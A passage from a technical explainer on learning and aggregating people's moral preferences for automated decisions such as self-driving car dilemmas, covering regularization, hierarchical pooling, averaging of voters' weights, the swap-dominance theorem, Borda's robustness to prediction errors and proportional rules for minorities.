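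Noothigattu and colleagues could have set aside a few of each voter's answers, fitted the model to the rest, and counted how many of the set-aside answers it predicted correctly. This measure, called *held-out accuracy*, would have shown whether the individual models had learned anything beyond the answers they were fitted to, though it does not test the group decision. The researchers do cite held-out results from a related project on food donations, in which many voters answered up to 100 questions and the models correctly predicted roughly 90% of comparisons.

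### Penalizing large weights

A common way to deal with separated answers is *regularization*, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. The usual version maximizes

L(β) − (λ/2) × (β₁² + β₂² + … + β_d²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As the weights grow, the penalty eventually outweighs any improvement in the fit, so there is always exactly one peak. In Bayesian terms, this is the same as assuming before the first answer that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

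For the voter who gave the three answers in the earlier table, the fitted weights with λ = 1 are 0.21 per person and an additional 0.82 per child, which makes a child worth nearly five adults. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.98 and 2.26, and a child is worth 3.3 adults. Her answers show only that a child is worth more than two adults. The penalty determines the exact multiple, which helps decide her vote even though nobody asked her about it and she would have no way of knowing its effect.

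A penalty also gives the redundant total an influence it did not have before. Suppose a voter values each of the 20 character types at 1. Without the total among the features, the squares of her weights add up to 20. With it, the model can give the total a weight of 20/21 and each type a weight of 1/21, and the squares add up to only 0.95. The predictions are identical, but the penalty is 21 times smaller. Including the total thus makes a regularized model lean towards valuing all characters equally, including dogs and cats. Whoever added the feature may not have intended this moral position, and its effect could be considerable when each voter gives few answers.

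Programmers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy. One voter's 14 answers are too few for this, so choosing λ requires answers from many voters. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies a different penalty for models with many features, and notes that some earlier corrections to the maximum-likelihood estimate do not apply when that estimate is not finite.

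The penalty above pulls every weight towards zero. If a voter never saw a pregnant woman in her dilemmas, and no other feature captures pregnancy, her model will give pregnancy no weight. That would be a poor guess if nearly everyone else gave pregnant women priority.

### Borrowing from other voters

Kim and colleagues instead pull each voter's weights towards the average of her group. They build on *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which used a *hierarchical Bayesian model* to describe how people acquire moral principles from those around them. A hierarchical model has two levels, one for individuals and one for their group, and it estimates both at once from everybody's answers.

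At the individual level, the weights of voter i in group g come from a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The vector w_g contains the group's average weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ_g measure how much members of the group differ on each feature, and the other entries measure which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that values infants highly will also value pregnancy highly. If these two weights are correlated in the data, a voter's choice in a case with an infant also changes the estimate of her weight for pregnancy, even if none of her cases included a pregnant woman.

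The group level also needs starting assumptions. Kim and colleagues give the group norm a normal distribution around zero and the covariance matrix a standard LKJ distribution, set so that weak correlations are slightly more likely. They model individual choices with the logistic curve.

For a single weight, if the errors are treated as normal, the estimate is an average of the group average and the value estimated from the voter's answers alone, each counted in proportion to the inverse of its variance. Suppose the extra weight for a child averages 0.6 in the group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one voter's few answers give −0.4, with a standard error of 1. The inverse variances are 4 and 1, so the estimate is (4 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.4.

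Her answers suggest that she puts adults first, but the model predicts that she will put children first. This is statistically reasonable, because a few answers can mislead and most people in her group favour children. If she gave nine times as many answers and they alone still suggested a value of −0.4, the standard error would fall to about a third of its current value and the model's estimate would be −0.09, which would at least match the direction of her answers.

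Kim and colleagues tested the model in the same experiment as their feature descriptions, again fitting it to eight answers per person. They drew groups of 4 to 128 respondents from a random sample of 10,000 people who had completed a session on the Moral Machine. One benchmark applied the same weights to everybody. Another fitted each person's weights separately, using a normal distribution to regularize them, which shows how well regularization works alone.

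The hierarchical model became more accurate as the group grew, while the separate models did not improve, since answers from other people have no effect on them. This difference is the main evidence for pooling. Eight answers are very few for estimating one person's 18 weights, but 128 people supply 1,024 answers from which to learn what is typical. The researchers credit the hierarchical model's gain over the separate models to its group level, and its gain over the other benchmark to its individual weights.

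Kim and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities with the time people took to answer, using 22,451 decisions by 1,727 respondents in the United States. People tended to answer faster when the model's prediction was further from 50–50. The fitting did not use response times, so this is independent evidence that the probabilities reflect how hard people find a question. Kim and colleagues suggest using response times in future models, because a quick answer may indicate a large difference in value. Each answer would then provide more information, which could help when data are sparse.

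The test can miss errors that matter for voting. It averages accuracy over all respondents, most of whom are fairly close to their group's norm, so a model could score well while mispredicting the dissenters.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions the assumption that people's moral views cluster tightly around a group norm. Sivill fitted a version of the model to a German study in which 201 people completed a series of drives in virtual reality, each with 24 test dilemmas about which lane to take. With six features, the hierarchical model predicted 82% of individual decisions. Greatly loosening the narrow assumption about how much people differ improved its accuracy significantly. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which pulls the estimates for unusual voters less towards the average, gave the best result on a single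 split of the data, but its results varied more between splits.

The participants had also rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others. When Sivill moved each person's starting point halfway from the group norm towards these ratings, accuracy rose to 85.5%, the highest in the study, though it varied considerably between splits of the data. This is modest evidence for Flanigan and Si's suggestion that researchers should ask people directly about their priorities. The method also pools data while relying less on other voters, because a voter's own ratings help fill the gaps in her answers.

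None of these changes removes the basic problem with pooling, which is that the model predicts that a voter who has made few choices will resemble her group. In the single-weight example, the model predicts that the dissenter will vote for the side she opposes, and it shifts the predicted votes of others like her in the same direction. This may not change the winner when the majority is large, but it could in a close vote. In either case, the majority would look larger than it is.

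The prediction also depends on who else is in the voter's group. Kim and colleagues say that a group can be a country, a culture or a region, and they illustrate the model with 99 respondents from Denmark. If the researchers assigned a voter to another country, her predicted votes could change even if her answers stayed the same. This matters more when she has answered fewer questions, so asking her more would reduce the effect. It would also make her model depend less on the penalty.

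If the aim is only to choose for the group, estimating each voter's weights may be unnecessary. Ge and colleagues prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, under certain assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to identify the average of the voters' weights in a large electorate.

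## Averaging all voters into one model

Noothigattu and colleagues also use the average of the voters' weights, but they first fit a model for every voter. Because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide, they combine these models in advance into a summary model. The summary model is itself a Thurstone-Mosteller model, with one vector of 23 weights. The car then only has to multiply each alternative's features by these weights, add up the results and choose the alternative with the highest total.

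### What the average is closest to

An ideal summary model would reproduce the *mean profile*. For any set of alternatives, each voter's model gives a probability to every ranking, and the mean profile averages these probabilities, counting every voter equally:

mean(σ) = [P₁(σ) + P₂(σ) + … + P_N(σ)] / N

Here σ is a ranking, N is the number of voters, and Pᵢ(σ) is the probability of σ in voter i's model. Thurstone-Mosteller profiles have no explicit formula, so Noothigattu and colleagues see no straightforward way to find the weights that come closest to this profile. They match utilities instead.

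In voter i's model, the utility of alternative x is normal with mean βᵢ·x and variance ½. The average of the N utilities is then also normal, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N), where

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

The summary model's utility for x has mean β·x and variance ½, and the task is to choose β. The researchers measure the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. In this case it works out as

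divergence = constant + (β̄·x − β·x)²

The squared term is zero when β equals β̄, whatever x is, so the average of the weight vectors minimizes the divergence for every alternative (the paper's Proposition 5.1).

The proposition concerns only average utility, which doesn't show how much voters disagree. If half the voters give a feature a weight of 3 and the other half give it −3, the average is 0, as if nobody cared about that feature. Ge and colleagues, who define social welfare as average utility, warn that maximizing it can leave some voters with very high utility and many others with very low utility. One correction they study subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of voters' utilities, but that standard deviation can't be calculated from β̄ alone.

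### Swap-dominance

The fourth step of the method applies a voting rule to the summary model's profile. For ten alternatives, this would require computing the probabilities of 3.6 million rankings, and someone would still have to choose the rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that neither the computation nor the choice of rule is necessary.

Their proof relies on a relation between alternatives that they call *swap-dominance*. Alternative a swap-dominates alternative b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as large a share of the profile as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In symbols, let π(σ) be the share of ranking σ, and let σᵃᵇ be σ with a and b exchanged. Then a swap-dominates b if

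π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every σ that places a above b

Suppose the voter from the earlier example, who gives each person a weight of 0.4 and each child an additional 0.6, ranks three options: sparing one child, two adults or one adult. The table gives the probabilities of her six possible rankings under the Plackett-Luce model.

| Child above two adults | Share | The same with the two exchanged | Share |
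|---|---|---|---|
| Child, two adults, one adult | 25.3% | Two adults, child, one adult | 22.3% |
| Child, one adult, two adults | 17.0% | Two adults, one adult, child | 12.3% |
| One adult, child, two adults | 12.7% | One adult, two adults, child | 10.4% |

The share on the left is larger in every row, so the child swap-dominates the two adults. Swap-dominance is much harder to achieve than a majority. In the profile of 19 voters on which plurality, Borda and Copeland disagreed, no alternative swap-dominates any other. For example, B beats A by 12 votes to 7 but does not swap-dominate it, because three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and only two rank them B, A, C.

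### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers every voting rule that is *anonymous*, *neutral* and *monotonic*. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, and a neutral rule treats all alternatives alike. Under a monotonic rule, if voters move a winning alternative up in their rankings, it still wins and no losing alternative becomes a winner. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions, as do most rules in common use.

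Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the profile comes from a Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, the alternative with the highest fixed utility wins or ties for first under every such rule.

1. **From utilities to densities.** Suppose a's fixed utility μ_a is at least as high as b's, μ_b. Take two possible values of the random utilities, u₁ and u₂, with u₁ the larger. Either a gets u₁ and b gets u₂, or the other way round. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the first outcome is e^(2(u₁ − u₂)(μ_a − μ_b)) times as likely as the second. The exponent cannot be negative, so this ratio is at least 1. The Plackett-Luce model has a different formula, but the inequality also holds there.
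2. **From densities to rankings.** The probability of a ranking is the total density of all the utilities that sort into that order. For every set of utilities that produces a ranking with a above b, exchanging the values of a and b produces the swapped ranking. By the first step, the original set is always at least as likely. Adding up over all the sets shows that a swap-dominates b.
3. **From rankings to rules.** Suppose that a swap-dominates b, and that a rule which meets the conditions nevertheless elects b and rejects a. Wherever a ranking with a above b has a larger share than its swapped version, move the surplus to the swapped version. In the table, this moves 3.0, 4.7 and 2.3 percentage points from left to right. These changes only raise b and lower a, so by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. But the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so by neutrality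 a must win. This is a contradiction, and therefore a must win whenever b does.
4. **To the winner.** By the first two steps, the alternative with the highest fixed utility swap-dominates all the others. Every rule elects something. If it elects one of the others, then by the third step it elects the alternative with the highest utility too.

The car therefore only needs to compare the totals β̄·x, without constructing the profile. A designer who prefers Copeland to Borda has no reason to object to the result.

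### When an alternative drops out

Suppose a self-driving car has three options and would choose to swerve. If a parked van then blocks one of the other two options, the car should still swerve. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property *stability*. It requires that if some alternatives are removed and at least one winner is still available, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain. Without stability, a machine that faces many overlapping sets of alternatives would make obviously inconsistent choices.

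In general, neither the Borda rule nor the Copeland rule is stable. Suppose one voter ranks five alternatives in the order x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Under Borda, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v are removed, y wins with 3 points to x's 2, although neither voter has changed her ranking of x and y. The researchers prove that this cannot happen under the Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, where both rules always choose the alternative with the highest fixed utility.

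They show that plurality can fail even when swap-dominance puts all the alternatives in a consistent order, using the following profile of 100 voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | a | b | c |
| 35 | b | a | c |
| 10 | c | a | b |
| 10 | a | c | b |
| 10 | b | c | a |

Here a swap-dominates b, and both swap-dominate c. But a and b tie with 45 first places each, so plurality elects both. Removing c gives its ten first places to a, so a wins alone by 55 to 45. Under a stable rule, b would have remained a winner. Borda and Copeland elect only a even when c is present, because they never elect an alternative that another one swap-dominates unless the dominance is mutual.

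This example does not apply to the car because nobody in it ranks the alternatives c, b, a, whereas both random utility models give every ranking a nonzero probability. Under those models, an alternative with a higher fixed utility is always more likely to rank first, so plurality is stable too.

### More rules and more kinds of noise

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends these results using two weaker relations, both implied by swap-dominance. In the first, a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. In the second, a dominates b by position if at least as many voters rank a first as rank b first, at least as many rank a in the top two as rank b there, and so on down the ranking.

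Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Partly for this reason, well-known rules such as Kemeny's and Dodgson's sometimes reject an alternative that a majority prefers to the winner. Fioravanti and colleagues show that if the model of the electorate excludes such cycles, these two rules and six others all choose the same winners. The same is true of all rules that, like Borda, give fewer points for each lower place, provided that position puts the alternatives in a complete order.

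The two relations can still favour different alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, equivalent to 11 voters, a beats b by 6 votes to 5, but b has more first places (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8). The paper proves that this conflict disappears when the random utilities come from a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, Gumbel, Poisson and gamma. The winners are then also stable.

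Fioravanti and colleagues argue that this agreement between different ideas of the best alternative justifies choosing it. The argument would be strong if the rankings came from the voters, but in the car's system they come from the summary model.

### An electorate of one

The profile in the theorem comes from a single weight vector, as if a pollster had repeatedly asked one average voter for her ranking and her answers varied only by chance. Averaging has already removed the disagreement between voters, so all the rankings are noisy versions of the same order, and every reasonable rule picks the alternative at the top of that order.

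Suppose each of the 19 voters had her own model, and that it reproduced her ranking almost every time. The mean profile would then be almost the same as the original table, and plurality, Borda and Copeland would again elect A, B and C respectively. If someone averaged the 19 models first, all three rules would elect the same alternative, so the choice of rule would not affect the outcome. The averaging would determine the winner, based on the sizes of the voters' weights, which the table of rankings does not show.

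Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, study electorates in which every voter has her own Plackett-Luce model. They ask how far the winner's average utility can fall below the best available. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter, here called k, measures how decisive the voters are. A voter who gives one alternative 1 and another 0 chooses the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−k). In a very large electorate, the best average utility is at most

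k × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

times that of the Borda or Copeland winner. If k is 5, such a voter chooses her favourite 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 5. For plurality, the worst case grows exponentially with k until the number of alternatives limits it.

These are worst cases, and ordinary electorates may do much better. But they show that the agreement in the theorem does not extend to voters who differ from one another, even if each voter follows exactly the kind of model the theorem requires. Noothigattu and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They suggest that a mixture of models could summarize the electorate more accurately than a single model, but they note that their theory would not apply to a mixture, and they leave open how to combine the models into a decision.

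### How one voter can outweigh three

Averaging also gives more influence to voters with larger weights. Suppose two alternatives differ only in that the first has one unit of a feature the second lacks. Three voters give the feature a weight of 0.5, and a fourth gives it −2. The average weight is −0.125, so the averaged model favors the second alternative, even though three of the four voters prefer the first.

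| | Weight | Predicted support for the first alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three voters | 0.5 | 69% |
| The fourth voter | −2 | 2% |
| Mean of the four predictions | | 52% |
| Summary model | −0.125 | 45% |

Three of the four voters probably prefer the first alternative, and the mean predicted support for it is about 52%. But the average weight is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2) / 4 = −0.125, so the summary model ranks the second alternative higher, even though only the fourth voter is likely to prefer it.

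Proposition 5.1 still holds in this example, since −0.125 is the best match for the average utility. But that weight is a poor match for the mean profile, where each voter counts for at most one vote, however large their weight. If the fourth voter's weight were −20, the mean predicted support for the first alternative would still be about 52%, but the average weight would be −4.6, and the summary model would predict support of about two in a million.

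The size of the fourth voter's weights reflects how consistently she answers, not how much she cares. Someone who applies a rule of thumb without much thought gets larger weights than someone who finds a dilemma agonizing and wavers between the two sides. The fourth voter's weights therefore don't show that she cares four times as much about the feature as each of the others, which would be one way to defend the result as fair.

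Economists and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise this objection to adding up people's reward functions, which describe numerically what each person values. Doubling one person's function can change the best policy for the group, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. They therefore strongly prefer methods whose results do not depend on scale, such as adaptations of the Borda count. Procaccia also co-developed the system that averages weight vectors.

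Separated answers make the problem worse, because the size of the fitted weights then depends on when the fitting program stops. When voters' weights are averaged, the stopping point affects how much each voter with separated answers counts in every future decision. It would matter much less in the mean profile, where it could only make such a voter's predicted vote more certain.

A simple remedy is to rescale every voter's weight vector to length 1 before averaging. Ge and colleagues define voters' weights this way because a ranking does not determine the scale of the utilities behind it. In the example, the weights become 1, 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.5, so the averaged model matches the preference of the three voters.

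Even after rescaling, voters do not have equal influence on every question. Suppose the three voters care about many things and each give this feature a rescaled weight of only 0.3, while the fourth voter cares about nothing else and gives it −1. The average is (0.9 − 1) / 4 = −0.025, so the fourth voter again prevails whenever two alternatives differ only in this feature. The result also depends on the features' units, because changing a feature's units changes the length of every vector that includes it.

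Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, also give every voter a vector of length 1 when they analyse averaging. In their model of two groups with opposing views, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases. They consider replacing the average of each weight with its median, which would stop anyone from gaining influence through extreme weights. In the first example, the median is 0.5 whether the fourth voter's weight is −2 or −20. But if all members of each group have the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins a disputed case.

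### What the agreement figures measure

To measure how often averaging changes the decision, Noothigattu and colleagues first simulated voters and used their true weights, so that any errors came from the summary alone. They compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner of the mean profile. With ten features and five alternatives, agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters increased. It reached 96.2% with three alternatives, and 94.7% with five alternatives and twenty features. The researchers drew all the voters' weights with the same spread around a common average, so they did not test what happens when a few voters have far larger weights than the rest.

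They then tested the summary of the 1.3 million models fitted to the Moral Machine data. Computing every voter's profile would have taken extremely long, so they estimated the mean profile by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing one ranking from that voter's model. They applied the Borda count to the sampled rankings. On 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner as the Borda count 98.2% of the time with two alternatives per case and 95.1% of the time with ten. Choosing at random would have matched 50% and 10% of the time.

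These figures show that averaging changed few decisions, given the fitted models. They don't measure how often the system decides as the real voters would, because both winners in each comparison come from the same models. As in the learning step, the researchers had no real group decisions to compare the winners with. If the models leave out something voters care about, such as whether the car swerves, the two winners can agree and both be wrong.

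The high agreement suggests that differences in the size of voters' weights seldom changed the winner in the test cases, probably because large majorities of Moral Machine users share a few strong preferences, such as sparing people rather than pets. The average and the mean profile then pick the same winner. The summary is most likely to pick a different winner when predicted support is close to even, as in the example with four voters. A designer would also most need a vote in those cases, since a few widely shared principles could settle many of the others.

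The 95.1% also depends on using the Borda count. With two alternatives, the common rules all follow the majority, so the 98.2% would be the same for any of them. With ten alternatives, the summary model's choice is still the same under every rule the theorem covers, but the winner of the mean profile can change with the rule. Agreement could therefore be higher or lower under plurality or Copeland.

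## Letting the predicted voters vote

Instead of averaging the voters' models, a system can keep them all and, when a case comes up, apply a voting rule to the rankings they predict. A voter whose model has very large weights then gets one vote, like everyone else. But the choice of rule matters again, because swap-dominance makes the rules agree only when a single model replaces the whole electorate. Some of the predicted rankings will also be wrong.

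### Ballots with mistakes in them

Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. They describe the computer's errors with the *Mallows model*. If a predicted ranking puts d pairs of alternatives in the wrong order, its probability is

P = φ^d / Z

where φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further mistaken pair multiplies the probability by φ. Statisticians usually apply this model to many people's opinions scattered around a single truth. Here each voter has her own true ranking, and the scatter represents prediction errors.

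Suppose φ is ¼ and a voter ranks three alternatives in the order A, B, C. The computer predicts her whole ranking correctly 61% of the time. It puts neighbours such as A and B in the right order 80% of the time, and A and C in the right order 91% of the time, so it is more likely to misorder alternatives that she ranks close together.

In the food donation project, the models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. If all those comparisons had been between neighbours, φ would be 1/9, and the computer would practically never confuse alternatives 30 places apart. Kahng and colleagues consider that too optimistic, so they treat the 90% as the accuracy for a voter's first choice against her κ-th choice, and look for results that hold for any κ. If κ is 10, φ is about 0.71, and the computer orders neighbours correctly only 58% of the time.

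Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. When φ is ¼, the votes change as follows.

| Comparison | True votes | Expected votes in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 48 to 52 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 | 59 to 41 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 80 to 20 |

Copeland's rule elects A on the true rankings but B on the expected predictions. The 55 voters rank A one place above B, and the computer often reverses that order. The other 45 rank B two places above A, which it seldom reverses. A majority count gives both preferences equal weight, so A loses more votes through errors than it gains. A larger electorate makes the wrong result more likely. The predictions give B a majority over A about two-thirds of the time with 100 voters and almost always with 10,000.

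The Borda count elects B with both the true and the predicted votes. The true scores are 110 for A, 145 for B and 45 for C, and the expected scores from the predicted votes are 107, 132 and 61. With three alternatives, errors of this kind shrink every gap between expected Borda scores by the same proportion (here 29%), so the order doesn't change. With more alternatives, the gaps shrink unevenly, and a narrow lead can disappear.

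Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of each result. The negative result covers every *pairwise-majority consistent* rule, meaning one that must return the order given by the majority comparisons whenever that order is complete and has no ties or cycles. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both qualify. For any φ and any number of alternatives from three up, there is a profile like the one above, with clear majorities, in which all these rules almost certainly reverse a pair once the electorate is large enough. In the example, A would be safe if more than 58 voters supported it. However, with 40 alternatives, φ at 0.71 and a second group that ranks A last, even 85% support might not be enough.

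The positive theorem is that Borda preserves wide leads. Suppose one alternative's average score per voter exceeds another's by at least 2s, where s is at least a constant times κ log κ. The chance that the predictions fail to keep the first ahead is then at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε can be made as small as one likes by choosing a larger constant. The proof uses the fact that the computer misplaces an alternative by s or more places in a given direction with probability at most φˢ/(1 − φ), which falls quickly as s grows. To overturn a wide lead, the computer would have to make large errors about many voters at once. Kahng and colleagues expect the result to extend to other rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower place, which would exclude plurality.

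Borda's choice is not necessarily right just because it is robust. In the example, Borda reliably elects B even though 55 of the 100 voters prefer A, so a supporter of majority rule could reasonably object. Kahng and colleagues also caution that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because the rules measure a lead differently.

They then simulated 100 voters and 40 alternatives, repeatedly added errors to the true rankings, and counted how often Borda reversed a pair. When the true rankings scattered around one common order, it reversed no pairs for φ up to 0.3, and fewer than 1% of even the closest pairs at 0.4. At 0.9 it reversed nearly half of the closest pairs, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap in scores grew. The low error rates are somewhat optimistic, because the same φ also controlled how much the voters differed from one another. With two opposed camps of about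 70 and 30 voters, the error rate for the closest pairs at 0.4 was well over 10%.

The simulations tested only Borda, so they don't show how much worse Copeland would do on ordinary profiles. Both theorems also assume independent errors, so they don't cover mistakes that all the models share. Still, the theorems give a designer who has to rely on predictions a good reason to prefer Borda, and Kahng and colleagues chose it for the food donation system.

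### Majorities that always win

Another problem is that even with perfect predictions, a large minority can lose every vote. Suppose 60% of voters hold one view, 40% hold the opposite one, and the machine faces 100 similar cases with two alternatives each. The common voting rules all follow the majority when there are only two alternatives, so the 60% get their way in all 100 cases.

Feffer and colleagues studied how a minority fares when the machine averages weight vectors instead. They assume that the differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction. Two voters then disagree about a random pair with a probability equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. Views at 90° to each other clash half the time, and views at 180° always clash. The minority's share of the disputed cases is

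(angle from the majority's vector to the average) / (angle from the majority's vector to the minority's)

For a split of 60 to 40, this formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputes that the 40% win |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

When the groups differ moderately, averaging gives the minority close to its fair share. The minority wins the disputes that depend on features it weights heavily and the majority weights lightly. Its share shrinks as the groups disagree more, which is when it most needs protection. But in this simple model, the minority would do worse if the designer replaced averaging with a majority vote on each case, because it would then get nothing in any row of the table.

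The figures also assume that people report their views honestly. If they don't, the majority can do better, because it can always choose a report that brings the average exactly to its true view, whatever vector the minority reports. At 90°, the minority's best response is to report its true view. The majority then exaggerates, reporting a view 42° further from the minority's than its true view is. Neither side can gain by changing its report, and the majority wins every dispute.

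Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever such a stable pair of reports exists. With a 60 to 40 split, one exists if the groups are less than about 138° apart. Beyond that, no pair is stable, because at least one group can always gain by changing its report. They argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the size of each group and where the average lies. A website visitor is unlikely to know this and can only answer questions about pairs, not submit a vector, so an organized campaign would have a better chance of gaining by misreporting.

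Drawing one voter at random and following her model would remove the incentive to lie. If a new voter were drawn for each case, the 40% would win about 40 of the 100 cases. Feffer and colleagues report the standard objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. They add that the ethics of self-driving cars may be one of the "momentous social decisions" for which the economist Richard Zeckhauser thought the method unsuitable.

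### Taking turns

A voting rule can also share decisions among voters without a lottery if it keeps a record of who has won before. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies such rules. In each round, every voter approves one or more alternatives, and the rule picks one alternative.

One of them, *Sequential Phragmén*, adapts a method that Phragmén proposed for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve the chosen alternative, starting with those who have carried the least so far. The rule picks the alternative that keeps the highest load among the voters sharing the new load as low as possible. In this example, three voters always want one thing and two always want the opposite.

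| Round | Load per voter if the three win | Load per voter if the two win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | The three |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | The two |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | The three |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie, which goes to the three |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | The two |

After five rounds, every voter has a load of 1 and the pattern repeats. Over 100 rounds, the 60% group wins 60 rounds and the 40% group wins 40.

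The rule also protects groups that agree only some of the time, and nobody has to define the groups beforehand. If a share α of the voters have an alternative they all approve in a share β of the rounds, then at least one of them must approve the decision in a share α × β of all rounds, rounded down to a whole number of rounds. The weakness is that the approving voter can differ from round to round. Two like-minded voters out of four deserve four decisions in eight rounds, but the guarantee could be met with one of them approving two decisions and the other approving two different ones. A stronger guarantee requires that a single member approve all four.

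The paper shows that *Proportional Approval Voting* always meets this stronger guarantee. This method counts a voter's first satisfying decision as 1, her second as ½, her third as ⅓, and so on, and maximizes the total. But it can only be used if every case is known in advance. The *Method of Equal Shares* gives each voter the same budget and charges those who approve a decision for it. It meets the stronger guarantee for groups that agree in every round, but the number of rounds must be known in advance. It can also postpone the minority's share. If voters split 60% to 40% over 100 rounds, the larger group pays less per member for each decision, so it would win the first 60 rounds and run out of money, leaving the last 40 to the minority. Of the three methods, only Sequential Phragmén suits a machine whose future cases are unknown.

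The researchers tried these rules on Moral Machine data. Each respondent gave too few answers to fit an accurate model, so they fitted a Plackett-Luce model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as one voter. They also trained a combined model on 100 samples from every country. Because the country models mostly agreed on random alternatives, the main test used the 500 alternatives, out of 240,000, on which the countries' rankings varied most. In each of 100 rounds, every country approved its favourite among 100 of these.

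The combined model picked the same alternative as a simple count of approvals in 84% of rounds. The three proportional rules, and two earlier ones with weaker guarantees, agreed with both less often. These five rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the countries at the 25th percentile better off. Although the combined model had equal data from every country, it behaved much more like a majority vote than a roughly proportional blend of their views.

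The paper calls this a small experiment and a possible starting point for more research. The experiment demonstrates the rules on cases chosen for disagreement, and provides little evidence of how often such cases would arise. Treating countries as voters also hides minorities within them. If 40% of people in every country held the same dissenting view, all 197 models might side with the majority, and then no proportional rule could give the dissenters any representation.

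The test also doesn't show how well the rules work when predictions are wrong, because it counts a country as satisfied whenever its model predicts approval. Under Sequential Phragmén, if a model wrongly predicts that a voter approves a decision, she may be assigned part of that decision's load and so lose priority in later rounds for a decision she didn't want.

### Sharing with a fixed set of weights

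Taking turns requires a shared record, and it means that the machine may decide identical cases differently. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, look for a single weight vector that shares decisions proportionally without either. They propose the *angular mean*, the vector θ that minimizes

α₁ × (angle between θ and θ₁)² + … + αₙ × (angle between θ and θₙ)²

where θᵢ is the weight vector of voters of type i and αᵢ is their share of the electorate. With two groups of 60% and 40%, the minimum lies two-fifths of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so the minority wins 40% of the disputes. At 170°, where ordinary averaging gives it 11%, the angular mean still gives it 40%.

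Baharav and colleagues prove that, with any number of types, each type agrees in the long run with at least its proportional share of the comparisons in the machine's rankings. Like Feffer and colleagues, they assume that differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction, but the angular mean stayed proportional when they tested it on other distributions.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because comparisons that nobody disputes also count. If the two groups are less than 108° apart, they agree on over 40% of comparisons, so even a machine that always followed the majority would satisfy the guarantee.

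The angular mean also gives strange results when groups are exactly opposed. Suppose 60% of voters care only about saving the younger person, and 40% care only about saving the older. The angular mean must lie 72° from the majority's vector, so it gives about three times as much weight to other features as to youth. Neither group cares about those features, and an arbitrary tie-break selects them. The result agrees with each group in proportion to its size because these irrelevant features settle most of the disputes.

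The choice of rule made almost no difference on real data. Baharav and colleagues used weight vectors for 137 Moral Machine voters, 404 people asked about kidney allocation and 19 participants in the food donation project. The Moral Machine voters' vectors were on average only 21° apart, and their ordinary and angular means differed by 0.03°. Under every rule, the Moral Machine voter who agreed least often still agreed with the outcomes of about 81% of the comparisons.

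To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each data set on which the voters differed most. The table shows what the worst-off voters received as a multiple of their proportional entitlement.

| Data, reduced to two features | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
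| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

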